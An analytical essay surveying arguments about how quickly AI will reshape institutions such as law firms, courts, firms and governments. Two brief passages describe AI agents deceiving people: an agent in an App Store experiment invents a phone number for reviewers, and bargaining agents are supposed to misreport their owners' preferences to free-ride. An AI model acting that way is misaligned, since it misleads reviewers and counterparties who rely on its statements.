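Legislators are still adding requirements to keep humans involved. Rhode Island requires grocery shops to staff one checkout for every three self-service ones, and seven states have recently passed laws requiring a human role in decisions about insurance coverage or payment. This is evidence that capable AI won't simply make such rules obsolete.

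The rules vary in strength, though. Rinehart notes that European countries have moved to one-person freight crews, so a staffing rule can change without a new breakthrough. A rule can also stay in force but stop serving its purpose. If a doctor has to approve 300 AI diagnoses in a day, the law still requires a person to make the decision, but the doctor no longer has time to make it.

### New entrants

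Arizona and Utah have loosened the rules on who can own businesses that provide legal services, and Utah also lets some providers operate outside the usual licensing rules. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of authorised businesses grew from 19 to 136 in Arizona but fell from 39 to 11 in Utah after the state supreme court tightened eligibility. Lawyers and commerce groups had asked the courts in both states to restrict the newcomers, even though Utah's regulator had received only 20 complaints.

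Businesses in both states could buy the same AI, so the difference between the states supports Curl and colleagues' view that rules matter more than the technology. But it also shows that rules can change within a few years. Arizona's count of businesses grew sevenfold in three years, which suggests that the process need not take decades. The count does not show how many clients these businesses serve, whether they charge less, or how many rely on AI.

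Some new firms are built around AI. In May 2025, the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Named solicitors remain responsible for its work, so the profession has absorbed the firm under its existing rules.

People can also buy legal help in smaller pieces. A client might draft a document with a chatbot and pay a lawyer only to check it, which takes much less time than a full consultation. This works best for wills and other matters with no opposing party. Nearly all the steps in such a job could move outside the law firm while lawyers still signed the documents and kept their legal monopoly.

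### Could AI do the work of adopting AI?

Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent might redesign the workplace that adopts it and train the staff. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not do any given thing a person can, including managing other AI systems. Companies could pay workers to be recorded doing a task, then train the next model on the recordings. That would get around one obstacle described in the original essay, that much of what an organisation knows is not written down.

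*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026), by Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 colleagues, describes an experiment that supports part of this objection. An AI agent was asked to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The coding was deliberately easy, but the agent also had to publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and take the app through review. It forgot where its login details were and invented a phone number for the reviewers. One of these errors required a person to step in, but the agent eventually succeeded.

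The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went to building and submitting the app. The agent spent most of the rest checking on the app's status, since Apple still decided when to approve it.

AI agents could shorten product development and early adoption considerably, but they would have more trouble with changes that need other people's consent. An agent can draft a new law on who may give legal advice, but a legislature has to pass it, and the bar association can use its own agents to oppose it.

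### Does software reach everyone at once?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give millions of people access to a new feature overnight, but that does not show how often they use it or for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, whereas electric power could not spread until wires and generators were built. Yet almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

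That figure comes from 2025, and use of the thinking models soon rose dramatically after OpenAI had ChatGPT choose the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as an example of good product design, but it also shows that a developer can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption for everyone at once. It helped that users did not have to change their habits, whereas a court that wanted AI to write its judgments would need changes to its procedures, and perhaps to the constitution.

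They concede that instant access probably makes diffusion slightly faster, and they think it explains why AI feels so much faster than the internet did. In the 1990s, people could put off deciding whether to go online until computers became cheaper, whereas with AI, people have to decide as soon as they hear of a new use.

### Does competition punish slow adopters?

Competition may push law firms to adopt AI only slowly, even though a firm that ignores it could lose its clients to one that charges half as much. Competition works best when customers can tell good service from bad, and legal clients often cannot, even after the case is over. They rely instead on signs such as the prestige of a lawyer's university. Many firms also bill by the hour, which gives them little reason to finish sooner unless clients insist on fixed prices.

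In litigation, competition may force both sides to adopt AI quickly, yet their clients may save nothing because each side has to match the other's extra work. Firms can therefore adopt AI quickly while the institution changes slowly.

Companies that do not wait for permission pose the harder challenge. Curl and colleagues note that Uber and Airbnb succeeded partly by accepting fines and growing so fast that lawmakers had little choice but to legalise their services. LegalZoom, by contrast, was small enough for its opponents to sue it state by state. A general chatbot that answers legal questions for hundreds of millions of people looks more like Uber, since a ban would anger voters who already depend on it. The chatbot would still need a court's permission to represent its users there, which is a stronger barrier than the taxi rules were.

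### What would count against the argument?

Critics also object that the thesis is compatible with almost any outcome. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it strikes many readers as "almost tautological" and call it a very weak claim. The *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI overtaking people within a few years, asked them what 2027 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025 but declined to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think human choices could lead to radically different futures.

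*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word because the thesis, as the post reads it, allows for AI that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts many of the points about slow diffusion but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change human life.

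Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI affects society only when people use it rules out very little, because the same is true of almost any technology. But they also claim that the effects will take decades because better AI cannot remove the obstacles to adoption by itself, and this could turn out to be false.

They have also changed how they state the thesis's conditions. In 2025, they argued that even AI that improved its own design would run into limits outside the laboratory, though they admitted in a footnote that such self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improvement. This is more cautious, but defenders could protect the thesis from refutation by identifying a discontinuity only after institutions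 had changed quickly.

Laboratory breakthroughs and disappointing models would neither refute nor support the argument that institutions will absorb AI slowly. The guide does predict some limits on AI's abilities, such as that it will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections, but those predictions could fail even if institutions changed slowly. Slow change is also weak evidence while AI remains unreliable, because nobody can tell whether the institution or the technology is causing the delay. The evidence becomes more informative as AI gets better at the work.

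Researchers could test the bottleneck argument in legal services by measuring the total time and cost of resolving ordinary disputes in states that keep their licensing rules, court procedures and number of judges. If both fell by half within five years, with no loss of quality, AI would have overcome the bottlenecks without the reforms that Curl and colleagues consider necessary. If they fell only in states that changed their rules, the argument would still stand, but whether change took decades, as predicted, would depend on how quickly other states followed.

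Narayanan and Kapoor consider it implausible that AI will automate a vast range of work across the economy at one moment, and they expect different sectors to change at different times. They would be wrong if banks, hospitals, schools and government offices all handed most of their core work to AI within two or three years of the same advance.

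## Why might AI replace institutions quickly?

The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly hold back organisations that are trying to change, such as a hospital that must rewrite its procedures before it can use AI. Many writers who expect rapid replacement accept that such organisations change slowly. They think people will switch to alternatives once AI makes it cheap to get the same service elsewhere, as taxi passengers switched to ride-hailing apps.

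### To make or to buy

The theory behind this expectation comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why companies exist. Someone who wanted to build cars could in principle hire every welder and accountant by the day, but every hire would bring transaction costs, from agreeing a wage to checking the work. A company avoids many of these costs by employing people and telling them what to do. It has coordination costs instead, because managers have to plan, give instructions and supervise. On Coase's account, a firm grows until organising one more task inside it would cost as much as buying the result outside.

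Suppose a bicycle company needs a gear. Making it in-house costs 100, plus 10 for coordination. A specialist supplier charges 90, but finding the supplier, agreeing a contract and checking the gear costs another 30. The company therefore makes the gear itself, for 110 instead of 120. The table shows two ways AI might change that calculation.

| Case | Make | Buy | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
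| Before AI | 100 + 10 = 110 | 90 + 30 = 120 | Make |
| AI cuts coordination to 2 and transactions to 6 | 100 + 2 = 102 | 90 + 6 = 96 | Buy |
| AI cuts coordination to 2 and transactions to 15 | 100 + 2 = 102 | 90 + 15 = 105 | Make |

The supplier's price advantage is 10, so the company should buy whenever transaction costs exceed coordination costs by less than 10. The gap is 20 before AI, 4 in the second case and 13 in the third, so the company should buy only in the second. If AI cut both costs by the same proportion, as in the second case, the gap would shrink and firms would buy more from outside. If AI were better at running a company than at dealing with outside suppliers, firms would keep more work in-house. Coase's theory identifies the costs to compare, but it does not by itself determine whether AI will make firms smaller or larger.

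### AI agents as buyers and sellers

The costs of using a market are largely the cost of people's time, which is the main reason to expect AI to reduce them substantially. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to search, negotiate and write contracts at very low cost, and to significantly change what firms make themselves and what they buy. They think agents will catch on first where people already pay an intermediary, as in property and recruitment. An agent could read every listing and ask for dozens of quotes at once. It could also start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026, because it does not get tired or have competing demands on its time.

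Agents might make new kinds of market practical. Economists have known since 1962 how to match two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. The method requires everyone to rank their options, which is too much work when there are thousands. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could work out the rankings from a description of what someone wants. Such a market could take over much of what recruiters do.

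Easier search can also make choosing harder. If AI writes a tailored cover letter for every vacancy, employers receive far more applications and learn less from each one. In *the black chord*, the blogger readsfast (2026) raises the more basic possibility that hiring is difficult because nobody has found a general way to recognise a good partner. It can take years to learn whether an appointment was good, so AI developers would also have little quick feedback to train on. In the bicycle example, AI might then remove almost all the work of finding suppliers but leave most of the work of judging them.

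AI agents could also fall short of expectations, as the internet did. Many economists expected it to narrow price differences between sellers, since customers could compare prices so easily. Shahidi and colleagues note that this largely failed to happen, and that firms may respond to AI agents by making their prices harder to compare.

Trust depends partly on who supplies the agent. Customers could bring their own or use the shop's, which Shahidi and colleagues call a "bowling-shoe" agent. The shop's agent may work better because it has the shop's data, but it may also steer customers towards whatever earns the shop most. Some shops already try to block outside agents. If they succeed, today's large online platforms could keep their position even in a market full of agents.

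Liability is also unsettled. If a company's AI agent orders 10,000 gears instead of 1,000, the company could be liable for delegating carelessly, or the developer could be liable regardless of fault. The European Union extended product liability to software and its updates in 2024, but Shahidi and colleagues describe the wider question as contested. A buyer who might have to pay for such mistakes will want someone to check each order, which adds a transaction cost. ARIA, a British government research agency, has planned a programme on trust between agents, although Obadia (2026), who wrote the case for it, argues that AI is already collapsing transaction costs.

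Some buyers and sellers no longer need a market once they have met. The Oxford Internet Institute drew this lesson from Homejoy, a platform for booking cleaners. Customers who found a cleaner they liked soon hired them directly, because they no longer needed the platform to vouch for a stranger. Agents may therefore change one-off purchases much more than work that depends on people knowing each other.

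### Applying Coase to the state

In *AI and Leviathan*, which the Foundation for American Innovation published in 2023, Hammond extends Coase's theory to government. Building a road requires agreement from so many landowners that private negotiation is impractical, so the state builds it. Residents could in theory sell a factory the right to pollute their air, but it is easier for the state to estimate the damage and tax the factory for it. Governments also set standards, such as time zones and units of measurement, that would be tedious to negotiate one deal at a time. On this view, the modern state is as large as it is partly because bargaining and monitoring have been difficult. If AI makes them easy, private arrangements could take over some of what governments do.

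Hammond gives airports as an example of how people already accept private control. Passengers submit to face scans and searches as a condition of entry, and in most rich countries the airports are privately owned. Private organisations do not have to respect people's rights in the way governments do, and they can turn away anyone who refuses their terms. Hammond thinks AI will widen this difference. The US Constitution protects an accused person from having to testify against themselves, but if AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, an employer could secretly run it on a recording of a worker's face. American law already restricts lie detector tests by employers, but Hammond doubts that anyone could enforce it against secret tests.

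The third part of the essay, also published by the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a scenario in which the US government barely changes. By 2035, regulators can no longer keep track of the economy, and consumers rely on private AI systems to tell them which food and products are safe. Companies take their disputes to AI arbitrators that decide within an afternoon. In the late 2030s, parents leave state schools for AI tutors, neighbourhoods run their own surveillance, and federal agencies hand more and more of their work to contractors. Some cities reincorporate as company towns in the 2040s.

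Hammond returned to the argument in a 2026 interview for the research organisation Forethought, discussing how falling transaction costs could push people towards private alternatives to government functions, and whether twentieth-century social democracy depended on the technology of its time. He also considered a model in which the state survives by changing. Estonia has put its public services online in a form that other software can use directly, so an AI agent could deal with the government on a citizen's behalf.

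Some of Hammond's historical evidence points towards a larger state. He cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and the telegraph let politicians monitor distant officials more closely. This resembles the third row of the bicycle table, where easier coordination keeps the work inside the organisation. Hammond accepts that AI could let regulators manage in much finer detail. He still expects governments to weaken on balance, because constitutions restrict how they can use AI and the private sector adopts it faster.

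Those two reasons apply much better to the United States than to China, and they need not apply to every democracy. In Hammond's scenario, countries with high trust and ministerial government reform their civil services successfully. The dates deserve little weight, and Hammond calls them informed speculation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* criticises such scenarios for describing institutions so simply that they are more likely to mislead readers than to guide policy. That seems a fair criticism of the timeline, but we can ask which public functions depend on costly bargaining without having a timeline.

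### Bargains in place of rules

Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Seb Krier, argues that AI agents could settle many of the conflicts that now need a public rule, such as a neighbour's noisy leaf blower or a factory's emissions. Suppose a factory disturbs 1,000 households, each of which would pay 5 for quiet, and soundproofing would cost 3,000. The households would pay 5,000 in total, so a deal could leave everyone better off, with a combined gain of 2,000. But if contacting people, agreeing terms and collecting the money costs 4 per household, or 4,000 in total, nobody attempts a deal, and the council bans night shifts instead. If AI agents could do this for 0.10 per household, or 100 in total, the deal would be worth making.

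Even when agents make negotiation easy, people are still tempted to let others pay. Every household gets the quiet whether it contributes or not, so an agent acting in its owner's interest might falsely report that the owner doesn't mind the noise. If half the agents did this, the rest would offer only 2,500 and the deal would fail. Shahidi and colleagues likewise expect agents to withhold information to get better prices. A council avoids the problem by making everybody pay. There are cleverer ways to design such a deal, but people would still have to agree to take part or be forced to.

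Somebody also has to decide whether the factory has a right to make noise or the households have a right to quiet, which determines who pays whom. Agents can trade such rights once they exist, but a legislature or a court normally has to create them.

Enforcement raises a similar difficulty. An AI arbitrator might rule that a supplier owes a customer 50,000. If the supplier deposited the money beforehand, software can release it at once. Otherwise the supplier can refuse to pay, and the customer needs a court that can seize the supplier's property. Private cities and private police also face this problem when they have disputes with each other. Hammond was an anarchist as a teenager and gave it up partly for this reason. He argues that without a dramatic change in technology, small private jurisdictions would conquer or merge with one another until they rebuilt central governments. In Center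 for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, he adds that in some cases property rights and the rule of law came from states becoming stronger.

Governments monitor behaviour, decide disputes and enforce their decisions, and AI mostly makes the first two cheaper. Commercial arbitration could therefore grow quickly, since companies already use it and courts already enforce its rulings. AI arbitrators could displace courts from much of their commercial work, although the parties would still rely on courts to make the loser pay.

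### Firms whose staff can be copied

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses Coase's theory to reach nearly the opposite conclusion about firms. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, he imagines companies in which AI does every job, including management. He expects them to become much larger than today's firms because their internal communication would be cheap.

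The main advantage of a company staffed by AI would be that it could copy its workers. With one outstanding AI engineer and enough computers, it could run a thousand copies instead of finding and training a thousand people. It could also copy a whole team that works well together. Google, for example, could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single AI chief executive, each with the same knowledge of the company's goals. Copies could also share what each one learned from a customer or a failed project, whereas a human company loses much of what an employee knows when that person leaves.

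If the bicycle company could copy the skills that let its supplier make a gear for 90, its own production cost would fall from 100 to 90. With 2 added for coordination, making the gear would cost 92. That is less than the 96 it would cost to buy the gear even if AI cut transaction costs to 6.

Established firms might find it hard to imitate firms built around AI. Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that outstanding companies do not clone themselves and take over every market because nobody can copy a group of people or the habits they have developed together. An established firm also has job descriptions, budgets and reporting lines that all assume human staff. It can give each employee an AI assistant without changing any of these, and so end up like the textile mill that ran its old shafts from an electric motor. A new firm can start with AI in every role. Hammond's scenario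 for knowledge industries in the Foundation for American Innovation essay is less stark, as he expects some incumbents to survive by merging while others go bankrupt, much as happened to publishers after the internet.

But if any company can rent copies of the same AI engineer, copying gives none of them an advantage. Patel recognises that something else would have to be scarce, and suggests data and intellectual property. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, but it would not get Tesla's self-driving software or the millions of hours of driving data behind it. This helps incumbents that have spent years collecting data, so a bank with decades of lending records might outperform a better-organised start-up.

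Factories also take time to build, even for a company that can copy its managers overnight, and the law still requires people in many roles. Copies of one manager would probably share that manager's blind spots, so a single error could spread through the whole company. Patel thinks a firm that planned everything internally could lose touch with what customers want, and that it would still need profits and losses to tell whether its plans were working. He also worries that shareholders, who already struggle to supervise executives, would know almost nothing compared with an AI management that had read every document in the company.

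Patel gave the essay only a 25 percent chance of roughly describing how such firms would work. The essay also doesn't cover when they will arrive. Erdil and Besiroglu explained in a 2025 interview with Patel why they thought AGI was still about three decades away. Even if the essay is right, employment would disappear but company law and share ownership would survive, because somebody would own these firms.

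### AI that speeds up AI research

Once AI is good enough to replace institutions, it might do so too fast for them to respond. If AI does AI research, each generation of models could help build the next one sooner, and society might face decades of technological change within a few years. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond says he expects institutions to change as much as they did during industrialisation, but in much less time.

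The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR combined interviews with data on computing power, staffing and AI use, and tracked models' scores on an index of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

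The result depends on how the benchmarks are analysed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. These findings are limited because the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

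METR measured how fast a company progresses when its researchers use AI, not how much of the research AI could do alone. As in the lawsuit, the work that AI does not speed up limits the gain. If AI instantly finished a quarter of a laboratory's work and the rest took as long as before, the laboratory would progress only about a third faster. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still led.

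AI that writes code and runs experiments can speed up a laboratory considerably even if people still come up with the best ideas. But good ideas could then become the bottleneck, and progress would stop accelerating until AI got better at producing them.

Doubling the pace of AI progress would also fall far short of compressing decades into a few years, since ten years of progress would still take five. Fitting thirty years into three would require a tenfold acceleration, far above even METR's highest estimate. The possibility is still worth taking seriously because, as Lorica reports, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

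Even if AI improves faster, adopting it is slow. In the Foundation for American Innovation scenario, Hammond argues, much as theahura does, that a general enough system could learn a job by watching an employee, so the company would not need a long integration project. That could plausibly speed up adoption for desk work in companies that wanted it. But it would not speed up the building of power stations, and Hammond names energy and capital as the limits on AI around 2030. In his scenario, general-purpose robots arrive only in the late 2030s, and he expects nursing, teaching and policing to become relatively more expensive in the meantime. Elections, notice periods and rights of appeal also run on fixed schedules unless the law changes.

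Rapid AI progress alone does not replace an institution. If it left a medicines regulator approving drugs ten years behind the science, patients might turn to unapproved treatments. The regulator would have lost much of its function, but nothing would have replaced it until someone else could reliably tell patients which drugs were safe.

### An overpowering state or an absent one

Bullock, Hammond and Krier's *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* considers what a rapid transition could do to liberal democracy. It borrows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which liberty survives where the state is strong enough to keep order and protect rights, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. A despotic state lies on one side of the corridor, and an absent state that cannot protect anybody lies on the other. In the second part of *AI and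 Leviathan*, Hammond illustrates the difference by comparing Switzerland with Afghanistan. Both are mountainous and have strong local loyalties, but Switzerland's decentralised government rests on working institutions.

AI could push a country out of the corridor towards despotism by making surveillance cheap. Police now review camera footage after a crime, but an AI system could analyse all of it as it is recorded. The state could then punish every minor offence, even where legislators expected officials to use discretion. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, an offence police officers often overlook. In 2022, the American road safety regulator made Tesla recall the software because every rolling stop was now visible in the code.

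AI could weaken the state by making society harder to observe. A government can tax and regulate only what it can see, and AI could help people create false identities or financial structures too intricate for an inspector to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their owners might also produce more activity than any agency could monitor. People and companies would then have less reason to obey the state, and those who could afford it would buy protection elsewhere.

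Bullock and colleagues do not say which failure is more likely, which makes the theory hard to test. The two effects might also cancel out. Digital payments have made ordinary spending much easier for governments to trace, while cryptocurrencies have opened new ways to launder money, and tax authorities have survived both. A government with AI inspectors facing taxpayers with AI accountants could end up roughly where it started. This balance is less reassuring for individuals, since a state might closely watch people on benefits but fail to track anyone who could pay for good advice.

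Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic. In *Liberalism Forever*, they argue that market economies under democratic government have repeatedly survived crises that people expected to destroy them, and that writers on the far future underrate these institutions. In an interview with Forethought, they claimed that most of the standard arguments for markets and democracy would still hold after transformative AI, and that several would become stronger.

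Democracies have adapted to economic upheaval before, but slowly. Industrialisation caused enough unrest to threaten liberal government, and democracies responded with social insurance, labour law and professional civil services. Much of that response came in the early twentieth century, more than a hundred years after the first factories. If AI brought change on the same scale within ten or twenty years, democracies would have to pass and carry out comparable reforms within three or four parliamentary terms. They have occasionally moved that fast, usually during a war or a depression.

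## Can AI damage institutions without replacing them?

A university could keep its buildings, degrees and fees after its students stopped learning much, and a court could keep issuing judgments after it stopped giving reasons anyone could check. Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, expect AI to do this kind of damage to many of the institutions democracies rely on. AI could also damage institutions that never adopt it, by letting people send them more applications, complaints and reports than their staff can read.

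### The argument of *How AI Destroys Institutions*

Hartzog and Silbey argue that for an institution such as a hospital or court to work, its people must know their roles, who answers to whom and what the institution is for. Its experts must train their successors and be able to use their own judgement without outside interference, and the public must believe that it does its job competently. An institution that meets these conditions can change its rules gradually without losing trust, which Hartzog and Silbey consider its greatest strength.

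Hartzog and Silbey's next premise is that AI's design encourages people to hand over tasks, automate choices and deal with a machine instead of each other, much as a mug's shape encourages people to pick it up and drink. They have in mind chatbots, systems that make predictions about people, and systems that make decisions automatically. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that they think most of the damage comes from AI that is working as intended.

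One argument is that AI will weaken expertise whether its answers are right or wrong. If the answers are usually right, managers under financial pressure replace people with AI. The remaining staff lose practice, and nobody teaches successors what an experienced colleague would have. If the answers are wrong, somebody has to find and correct the mistakes.

AI also shortens decisions by removing the points at which people could object. When an insurer uses AI to choose which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn that the bill is higher but not whether there was a good reason. The people who built the system have in effect made a moral choice that the insurer's staff would once have had to defend. Hartzog and Silbey also give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a false alarm.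 They argue that AI has nothing at stake and no reason to defy its superiors.

Finally, Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI isolates people. Colleagues who rarely work together have fewer chances to settle disagreements or develop a common purpose. They cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", AI output that creates more work than it saves. Of these workers, 42 percent came to see the sender as less trustworthy and 50 percent as less capable.

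| Institution | What it depends on | How AI would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Predictable rules, public reasons and judges who answer for their decisions | Nobody can explain or properly contest a sentence that software calculated |
| Universities | Academic freedom, peer review and teaching between people | Students skip the effort of learning, and research shifts towards questions that suit quantification |
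| The press | Fact-checking, public corrections and reporters willing to anger powerful people | Cheap AI content competes for attention and takes far more effort to refute than to produce |

These changes would make institutions rigid and less legitimate. A system trained on past decisions would keep applying old rules, and staff who no longer made the decisions would be less likely to notice when the rules had stopped working. People who could not see why a decision was made would have less reason to accept it. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that institutions that cannot adapt and have lost public trust will not survive.

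The evidence for the individual steps in Hartzog and Silbey's argument is thin. Their main source on declining skills is a survey in which office workers reported how much effort they put into thinking when they used AI. Neither that survey nor the one on workslop followed an institution over time. Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI rarely produces original ideas is also weaker now that AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This doesn't undermine their argument about decisions, because a system can be original and still be impossible to hold responsible.

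### Trouble before AI, and better design

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. In his response, whose summary is reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he asks what AI is supposed to be worse than. Most people who use a chatbot for a legal problem cannot afford a good lawyer, so their alternative is often no help at all.

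In a review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Horwitz argues that institutional decline began before AI. His example is the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters protested against the editor of the opinion pages, a separate department, and the publisher gave in. Horwitz calls AI "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire", because in his view staff had already stopped respecting roles and hierarchy.

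Hartzog and Silbey accept that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time" and that removing AI would not necessarily repair them, but they argue that adding it would weaken them further. This is a reasonable answer to Horwitz, since AI could destroy institutions by accelerating a decline that had already begun, but a poor one to Perlman, who thinks AI might repair some of their weaknesses.

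Better design might also prevent much of the harm. Hartzog and Silbey discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson that a government office use AI only if a named person remains accountable, staff can check that the system works, and its use does not undermine the office's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that such safeguards would last, because people under pressure to save money or finish quickly tend to weaken them. They also claim that AI would do substantial damage even in the best conditions.

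Dutch experience supports parts of both positions. Taxpayers could still go to an independent judge after a computer had assessed their returns. Yet Hartzog and Silbey note that the tax authority, using software, falsely accused some 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and left them without recourse. Automation therefore does not always destroy accountability, but even a rich democracy with working courts can fail to protect it.

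The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who admires Hartzog and Silbey's paper, thinks its criticisms apply to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he suggests adding "Generative" to the paper's title. The abstract of the June 2026 revision calls "current AI systems" a death sentence for civic institutions, which leaves open the possibility of better systems. *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, a Lawfare interview (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026), discusses the case for tools built for a particular institution. If such tools can work, the damage is not inevitable and depends on what institutions buy and how they use it.

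### When applying takes no effort

A court that banned AI from its own offices would avoid most of the problems Hartzog and Silbey describe, but it could still receive thousands of lawsuits written with AI.

Many institutions have relied on the effort of applying to limit how many people apply. A lawsuit, a grant proposal or a job application used to take hours or days to write, which deterred people who did not expect to succeed, as well as people with good cases who lacked time or education. Institutions hired enough staff to handle those who still applied.

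Suppose a permit office can review 1,100 cases a month and receives 1,000. AI makes the forms easy to complete, and 2,000 now arrive each month. The backlog grows by 900 a month, so after a year 10,800 cases are waiting, and a new applicant can expect to wait nearly ten months. The office then buys software that doubles its speed to 2,200 cases a month. That is only 200 more than it receives each month, so clearing the backlog takes 54 months. To clear it within a year, the office would have to review 2,900 cases a month, more than two and a half times its original capacity.

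The calculation assumes that applications stay at 2,000. In practice a ten-month wait would put some people off, and the backlog might stop growing. Delay would then limit applications as effort used to, but it would mainly exclude people who could not wait that long.

Applicants can usually start using AI sooner than reviewers can. Someone who submits a flawed application may lose nothing, but an official who wrongly rejects one can cause someone to lose a home or a job, so the office has to test its software and perhaps change its rules first. Some institutions also cannot expand or turn people away. *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine, was able to close temporarily to submissions in February 2023 after receiving five times as many stories as usual. A magazine can also hire more editors, as Shah and Levy (2026) observe in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, but only Congress can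 create more federal judgeships, and federal courts cannot simply decline to hear cases.

### Flooded courts

Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases filed since the 2005 fiscal year, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For almost two decades, people representing themselves accounted for about 11 percent of cases. By 2025 their share had reached 16.8 percent, and their cases had risen from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Lawyers did not file fewer cases. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate study, found a similar increase and put the share at 22.3 percent in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year.

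The pattern is what one would expect if AI were responsible. Nearly all of the increase came from people bringing lawsuits rather than defending against them. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is setting out the facts clearly, and was largely absent from patent cases. Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through a program that detects AI writing. It flagged 1 percent of complaints from 2023 and 18 percent from early 2026, with one false alarm among 800 complaints from before ChatGPT.

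Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that none of this proves AI caused the rise. Shah and Levy agree that they cannot prove this, because everyone gained access to the same chatbots at the same time, leaving no group without AI for comparison. They argue only that the figures are hard to explain if AI played no part. The detector would also miss anyone who asked a chatbot for advice but wrote the complaint without its help.

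Local causes can also matter. Kim (2026) reports in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* that people without lawyers filed over 1,100 cases in Vermont in 2024, where about 45 a year used to be normal. Many were immigrants suing over delayed applications who chose the district because it was quick. A popular online guide told them to draft the papers with Microsoft's chatbot and pay a lawyer $150 to polish them, but it appeared in December 2024, too late to explain most of that year's rise. Shah and Levy's national results hold when Vermont is excluded.

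Each case also creates more work than before. By mid-2025, a case without a lawyer generated an average of 23.3 court record entries in its first 180 days, compared with 16.9 before AI. Since there were more of these cases, the total number of such entries per court had risen by 158 percent. But the courts still closed about the same share of these cases within 180 days, so a backlog like the permit office's had not appeared on this measure. One reason may be that total civil filings had risen by only about 14 percent, while the permit office's caseload doubled.

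Some judges find the new cases easier to handle. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she gets through AI-drafted motions faster than those litigants wrote themselves, although she has to watch for invented cases. But clearer documents have not yet led to more victories. Levy told MLex, for *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that people without lawyers still very rarely win. AI may be helping courts if their function is to hear people, but there is little sign so far that it helps them give people with good cases what the law owes them.

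State courts, which handle most American civil cases, will be a harder test. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025) cites an estimate of 100 million cases of all kinds a year. State courts have simpler rules and lower fees, so Shah and Levy expect a larger surge there. Many of these courts also rely on defendants not contesting their cases. Campbell Law Observer's *AI's Threat to Judicial Economy* reports that only 4 percent of defendants in debt cases file an answer. If AI helped 20 percent use their existing right to answer, courts would be overloaded with five times as many contested debt cases, even if collectors filed no more lawsuits. AI also lets collectors file more.

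In the interview with Forethought, Hammond warns of "distributed denial of service" attacks, in which people deliberately flood courts and regulators. The term comes from computer security, where attackers shut down a website by having many machines send it more requests than it can answer. A company that wanted to delay a regulation could similarly have AI write thousands of different objections, each plausible enough to need a reply.

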